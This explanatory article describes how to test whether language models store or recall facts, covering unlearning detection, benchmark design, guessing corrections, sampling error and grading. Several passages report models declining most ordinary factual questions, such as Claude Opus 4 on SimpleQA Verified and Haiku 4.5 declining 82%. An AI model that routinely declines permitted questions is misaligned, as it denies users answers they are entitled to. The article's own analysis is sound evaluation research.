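Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested several methods of detecting suppressed facts on small models whose contents were known. Some models had never learned the birth cities of 48 invented people. Others had learned them and then gone through unlearning with their lower layers frozen, so those layers still held the information. The models' answers barely distinguished the two groups, with an AUC of 0.51 to 0.58. Probes separated the groups well, and so did relearning, which measures how much a model improves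 on some of the people after retraining on others.

Kaleem then applied both tests to ordinary unlearning methods. The table compares models based on Qwen3-0.6B with one that never learned the facts. NPO lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, and RMU disrupts the model's hidden states. The relearning range in the first row also includes results from GPT-2.

| Model | Probe on the last layer (AUC) | Relearning (AUC) |
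|---|---|---|
| Facts known to be suppressed | 0.83–0.88 | 0.65–0.80 |
| After NPO | 0.57–0.62 | 0.58–0.61 |
| After RMU | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The tests clearly disagree about RMU. The probe found no trace of the facts, but the model relearned them easily. A probe reads hidden states, and the weights can hold information that doesn't appear in those states. Kaleem sees a similar disagreement for NPO, but both scores are only a little above 0.5. Kaleem ran the relearning test on just one model that had never learned the facts, so it is unclear how much these scores vary by chance.

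Every unlearned model also gave the right city a much lower probability than the model that had never learned the fact. Kaleem argues that nothing would push the true city below the others in a model without the fact. But this measure doesn't compare the true city with the other 11 possible cities. The two GPT-2 models with suppressed facts still ranked the right city first for 14.6% of questions, compared with 8.3% by guessing, so training may have lowered the probability of every city after these names. The low probability is good evidence that somebody tried to remove a fact about the person, but weaker evidence that the model still holds the fact.

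A model may also answer correctly after unlearning has removed the direct association, by reasoning from related facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that models can often do this. To exclude such cases, Deeb and Roger apply their definition only to facts that are practically impossible to guess from general knowledge, such as whether an organisation dates from 1948 or 1949.

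## Designing an evaluation that separates storage from recall

Most factual benchmarks have one question per fact. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) built a widely used one, *SimpleQA Verified*, from the 4,326 short questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA, which *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced. They removed near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They also corrected or dropped questions on which sources disagreed, and favoured those that three leading models had got wrong. Models that could search the web answered the remaining 1,000 almost perfectly, so nearly all have answers that a model can find.

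A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The table shows some of the 2025 results, without search.

| Model | Attempted | Right, of all questions | Right, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 50.9% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 40.4% | 17.3% | 42.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered almost three times as many of these questions correctly as Claude Opus 4, but that doesn't mean it knows almost three times as many of the facts. Opus declined nearly two thirds of the questions, and the table doesn't show how many of those it would have got right. The last column doesn't show this either, because Opus probably attempted the questions that were easiest for it.

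How often a model declines to answer depends heavily on the instructions. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports the research group's own runs of that test. Given the questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 the group began telling models that wrong answers carry no penalty and that they should give their best guess. Across the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

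The same problem affects newer benchmarks. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the harder version from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise a model for declining to answer.

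On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 67.2% for Fable 5.1 and 65.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5. Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer to 72.6% of the questions it did not get right, and Fable 5 to 63.6%. That is 23.8 wrong answers per hundred questions for Fable 5.1 (32.8 × 0.726) and 22.0 for Fable 5 (34.6 × 0.636). Fable 5.1 therefore gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong answers per hundred questions than Fable 5. A model could show the same change by attempting more questions, without having stored anything new.

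### Three claims and the evidence for each

A tester should decide what to claim about a fact before choosing the tests, because the possible claims need very different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model will answer this query | Many samples of that exact query, under the settings that users will have | A different instruction, language or thinking setting |
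| The model can answer under some query | One query that produces the answer clearly more often than guessing would | Hints, lucky guesses and inference from other facts |
| The model does not hold the fact | Failure on every kind of test, including tests that detect similar facts known to be stored | A query that nobody tried, or a refusal |

A benchmark that asks one question per fact supports the claim that a model will answer correctly, if the tester samples each question several times. A correct answer that is hard to guess is also evidence that the model can answer. A wrong answer supports neither claim, and it is very weak evidence that the model has not stored the fact.

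A developer's claim that a model lacks certain information matters most when that information is dangerous or private. Refusals are not evidence for such a claim. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw Claude Fable 5 refuse nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Some evaluations pass refused requests to an older model and count its answers, so the score combines the performance of two models. Neither the refusals nor the combined scores show what Fable 5 has stored.

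A run of failures sets only an upper limit on how often a query would succeed. If a query has a success rate r, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the failures leave reasonably open:

- 8 failures: 31%
- 128 failures: 2.3%
- 1,000 failures: 0.3%

If an answer has a 0.3% chance of appearing on each try, someone who can try 1,000 times would still extract it about 95% of the time. The limit also applies only to the query tested, and another wording or language may succeed much more often.

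To show that a model lacks a fact, a tester therefore needs evidence beyond the model's answers. The best comparison is an otherwise identical model that never learned the fact, as in Kaleem's experiments on unlearning. Probes and retraining should then reveal no more of the fact in the tested model than in the reference model. Usually only the developer can provide such a reference model, so outside testers should make a narrower claim, such as that none of 500 listed queries produced a person's telephone number in 1,000 attempts each.

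### Choosing the facts

The questions should have answers that do not change. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) accepts questions about permanent facts and questions that fix a date, such as "Who was the US president in 1995?" It also requires Wikipedia to support every answer, which makes it likely that the fact appeared in the model's training data. The results therefore apply mainly to well-documented facts, and a tester interested in obscure ones has to include them separately.

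Both *The FACTS Leaderboard* and SimpleQA Verified filter for hard questions. This keeps a benchmark useful as models improve, but it distorts any estimate of how much they have stored. The filter keeps a question if models fail to answer that particular wording correctly, so the benchmark also includes facts that the models could state if asked differently. Drawing facts at random from a defined source is better for a study of storage and recall.

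Each fact also needs a single answer, and sources disagree more often than a tester might expect. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreements found in little-used web text to create 1,094 questions that each have more than one documented answer. Some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26, 1910, and others as August 27. Human reviewers checked the answers against the original documents and independent sources. The models had to answer without any documents.

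| Model | All documented answers | Some but not all | None, or a wrong answer included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The strongest models almost always recalled at least one documented answer, but they gave all the documented answers for only about half of the questions. Pan and colleagues counted the documents supporting each answer and found that models recalled a fact more often when more documents supported the more common answer. Whether models recalled every answer depended more on how many documents supported the less common one.

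A model may still have the omitted answer stored in its weights. A question such as "What birth date was reported for Mother Teresa?" invites a single date, and a model may also leave out a date it treats as a mistake. The study did not test separately whether each model had stored the answer it left out. A tester who wants to use such facts should treat each documented answer as a separate fact and ask for it directly, for example by asking whether any source gives a different date. In an ordinary benchmark, it is safer to drop the question, because a grader that accepts only one answer would mark the other documented answer wrong.

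### Writing the queries

The tester writes several queries for each fact. These should include direct and reverse questions, each in at least two wordings, and at least one other format, such as a list entry. Adding a second language helps if the tester first checks that the model recognises the names in it.

Reverse questions are the hardest to write. For example, "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" has many answers, so Calderon and colleagues add the director's name, Paola Cortellesi, to identify *There's Still Tomorrow*. They discarded 31.5% of the remaining facts because the direct question and its reverse did not form a valid pair or the pair was trivially easy.

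Adding the director's name may let a model answer correctly from what it has stored about Cortellesi's films, without any link to the festival. A simple check is to ask only for a film by Cortellesi. If the model names *There's Still Tomorrow* just as often, its success on the full question is not evidence that it has stored where the film premiered.

Three more tests help explain the failures: a context-rich task like WikiProfile's with thinking off, a recognition task with plausible wrong options, and a repeat of the recall questions with thinking on.

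For results with thinking, the evaluation needs to report both how often at least one sample is right and how often most samples are right. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think improved on both measures. When simply told to reason step by step, the Gemma 3 models above the smallest size answered more questions correctly at least once but fewer consistently. This suggests that the instruction made their guesses more varied rather than improving their recall.

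The tester also needs control questions of the same types as the main questions, but about facts that the model cannot have stored, such as events after its training text ended. To check an individual fact, the tester can use an invented name. If a model answers "Oasis" when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk in Manchester, the tester can ask the same question about a Manchester club that never existed. If the model still answers "Oasis", it is probably guessing from the city.

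Widely known facts serve as the opposite control. If a model fails the context-rich task even for those, something is wrong with the task.

### Correcting for guesses

In a multiple-choice test with m options, a model that guesses at random is right 1/m of the time. If the model either recognises the answer or guesses at random, and p is its share of right answers, then the share it recognises is

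(p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

If a model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly, its score corrected for guessing is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60%. A raw score below 25% gives a negative corrected score, which usually means that the model favored wrong options.

Correcting for guessing can change a conclusion considerably. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough*, tested a 4-billion-parameter chat model's recall with fill-in-the-blank questions and its recognition with single-choice questions. When the model failed a recall question, it passed the matching recognition test 37.8% of the time. If there were four options and a guesser passed a quarter of the time, the corrected share would be (0.378 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 17%.

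To reduce the effect of position, Jiang and colleagues asked each recognition question in four versions, moving the right answer each time. If a pass required four right choices and each guess was independent, a guesser would pass 0.4% of the time (0.25⁴), and guessing would explain almost none of the 37.8%. But a model may guess by picking the most plausible-looking name wherever it appears. Moving the options does not correct for such guesses. The true figure could therefore lie anywhere between 17% and 38%, but the result still shows that recall failures are not all alike.

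Open questions and context-rich tasks have no fixed guessing rate of 1/m, but the control questions can be used to estimate one. If a model correctly completes 70% of texts about real facts and 20% of similar texts about later events, the corrected share is (0.70 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 62.5%. These corrections apply to averages, so they can't show which right answers were guesses.

### Allowing for chance between samples

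Repeated samples show how reliably a model answers, but a small number can easily put a fact in the wrong category. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and the tester counts the question as passed if more than half of eight samples are right. The model then needs at least five right answers:

P(5) + P(6) + P(7) + P(8) = 0.279 + 0.209 + 0.090 + 0.017 = 0.594

The model passes a question only 59% of the time, although its true rate of correct answers is above one half. If the fact counts as known only when the model passes four such questions, and the samples are independent, the chance that it counts as known is 0.594⁴, or 12%.

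| Right answers in the long run | Passes one question | Passes all four |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 2% |
| 60% | 59% | 12% |
| 70% | 81% | 42% |
| 80% | 94% | 79% |
| 90% | over 99% | 98% |

WikiProfile's rule for storage is easier to pass than its rule for knowledge, so a fact the model gets right 60% of the time on every task would look stored but not directly recalled in about 73% of runs.

Eight samples per task are enough for stable totals on WikiProfile, but not for a reliable label on each fact. Testing more facts doesn't remove the bias against facts near the threshold. With 32 samples per question, a fact the model gets right 60% of the time would pass one question about five times in six and all four about half the time. If the label on a particular fact matters, the tester should repeat the tests with new samples.

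### Grading and reporting

Graders need more than two categories. Calderon and colleagues use four: *correct*, *incorrect*, *partially* (too general or too specific), and *other* (refusals and answers the grader cannot judge). For example, when asked whose activities an FBI operation tried to subvert, a model answered "The Black Panther Party". The expected answer was Fred Hampton, one of the party's leaders, so the grader marked the response *partially*.

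WikiProfile's grades ignore partial answers and refusals, so they can be badly misleading when a model often declines to answer. A model that gave one right answer and refused seven times would get a perfect grade of 1/(1 + 0). Partial answers and refusals made up under 5% of responses on WikiProfile, but a model as cautious as Claude Opus 4 was on SimpleQA Verified could easily get misleading grades. A tester should publish the share of right answers both among all samples and among attempted ones.

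How an evaluation handles missing grades matters more for weak models. When Calderon and colleagues dropped every fact with even one ungradable question, they lost about 5% of the facts for Gemini 3 Pro but 46% for Gemma 3 1B. They settled on dropping a fact only if both questions of a pair were ungradable, which cut the losses to about 1% for Gemini and 10% for Gemma.

Haas and colleagues add two useful grading rules. Each numerical question has a stated range of acceptable answers. For example, when the correct answer is 8,282 UN volunteers, the grader accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. A response that lists several candidates without choosing one counts as not attempted, so models can't raise their scores by listing every possibility.

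Finally, the report should give the result of each query beside any combined label. The table shows an example for the Boardwalk concert, with invented counts out of eight.

| Query | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did Oasis play their first gig? | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The same question in conversational wording | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk? | 2 | 5 | 1 |
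| The same reverse question in conversational wording | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| The reverse question in Spanish | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| The reverse question with four options | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The reverse question with thinking | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| An article that breaks off before "Boardwalk" | 8 | 0 | 0 |

A label such as "stored but not directly recalled" would leave out that the model fails only on English reverse questions without thinking. The Spanish result is the most informative because the model named the band without options or thinking, either of which would let it work from the band to the venue. It can therefore probably get from the venue to the band. Asking the invented-club question in Spanish would show whether it was guessing.

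### Cost and access to the model

Testing a leading model on all of WikiProfile costs about $500 for 344,000 responses, or 160 per fact. Leaving out the multiple-choice tasks cuts the number of responses by 40%.

A tester can reduce the number of responses further by working in stages. Gemini 3 Pro passed all four recall questions without thinking for 72% of the facts. Starting with those four questions and running the context, recognition and thinking tests only on the other 28% reduces the average from 160 responses per fact to about 54. The tester should also run the later tests on a random sample of the facts that passed, to check that those tests work.

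The choice of tests also depends on how much access the tester has:

- *Text only.* The tester can vary the wording, direction, language, context and thinking. This is enough to show that a model can answer, and how reliably.
- *Control over the start of the reply.* First-token cues become possible, with crossed cues to control for guessing.
- *Token probabilities.* The tester can compare right and wrong answers that the model would rarely generate.
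- *Weights.* The tester can train probes, with controls for clues in the text, or replace hidden states and retrain the model on related facts.

If evaluators can see only the model's text output, the context-rich task is the best addition to the recall questions, because it can elicit an answer without showing it to the model. A recognition task takes little effort and is worth including, but it is weaker evidence that the model has stored the fact.

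### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

The pattern of results suggests what to try next:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fails every test, while the controls work | The model probably hasn't stored the fact | Train on varied text that states it, or use a larger model |
| Passes only with the surrounding text | A recall failure, or a weak link to the subject's name | Recall practice, or training text with more varied wording and order |
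| Fails only reverse questions | A missing or weak reverse link | Text in both orders, or thinking |
| Passes only with thinking | The fact is hard to reach directly | Turn thinking on, or train direct recall |
| Fails in one language | Trouble with the name, translation or recall | Check the name and the translation first, then train for consistency |
| Declines | Caution or a safety rule | Change the instruction if an answer is appropriate |

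Someone who only needs right answers can often let the model search without diagnosing why it failed, since search helps whether the fact is missing or hard to recall. The distinction matters more to developers and to anyone who needs a model to work without search.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether training works better when it targets the cause of a model's errors. They trained a small model on a company's safety documents over several rounds. In each round, their method estimated whether the model mainly lacked the information, failed to recall it or failed to use it, and then selected training examples to match. After the training, they asked the model 600 questions.

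| How they chose the training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Recall practice throughout | 23.2 |
| The first diagnosis, reused in later rounds | 39.0 |
| Practice in using the facts throughout | 48.0 |
| All the training examples at once | 50.5 |
| The location of the errors, without a diagnosis | 53.8 |
| A new diagnosis before each round | 58.9 |

Making a new diagnosis in each round gained about five points over knowing only where the errors were, a modest improvement measured on 600 questions with one small model. Reusing the first diagnosis lost about 20 points. Developers should repeat the tests after each round because training can turn a missing fact into one that the model has stored but cannot yet recall.

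The results are less informative about recall itself. Many of the questions required the model to understand or apply the documents, which helps explain why recall practice alone did so badly. In the last round, the score for applying facts rose from 56.4 to 69.2, while the score for recalling them rose only from 37.1 to 38.9.
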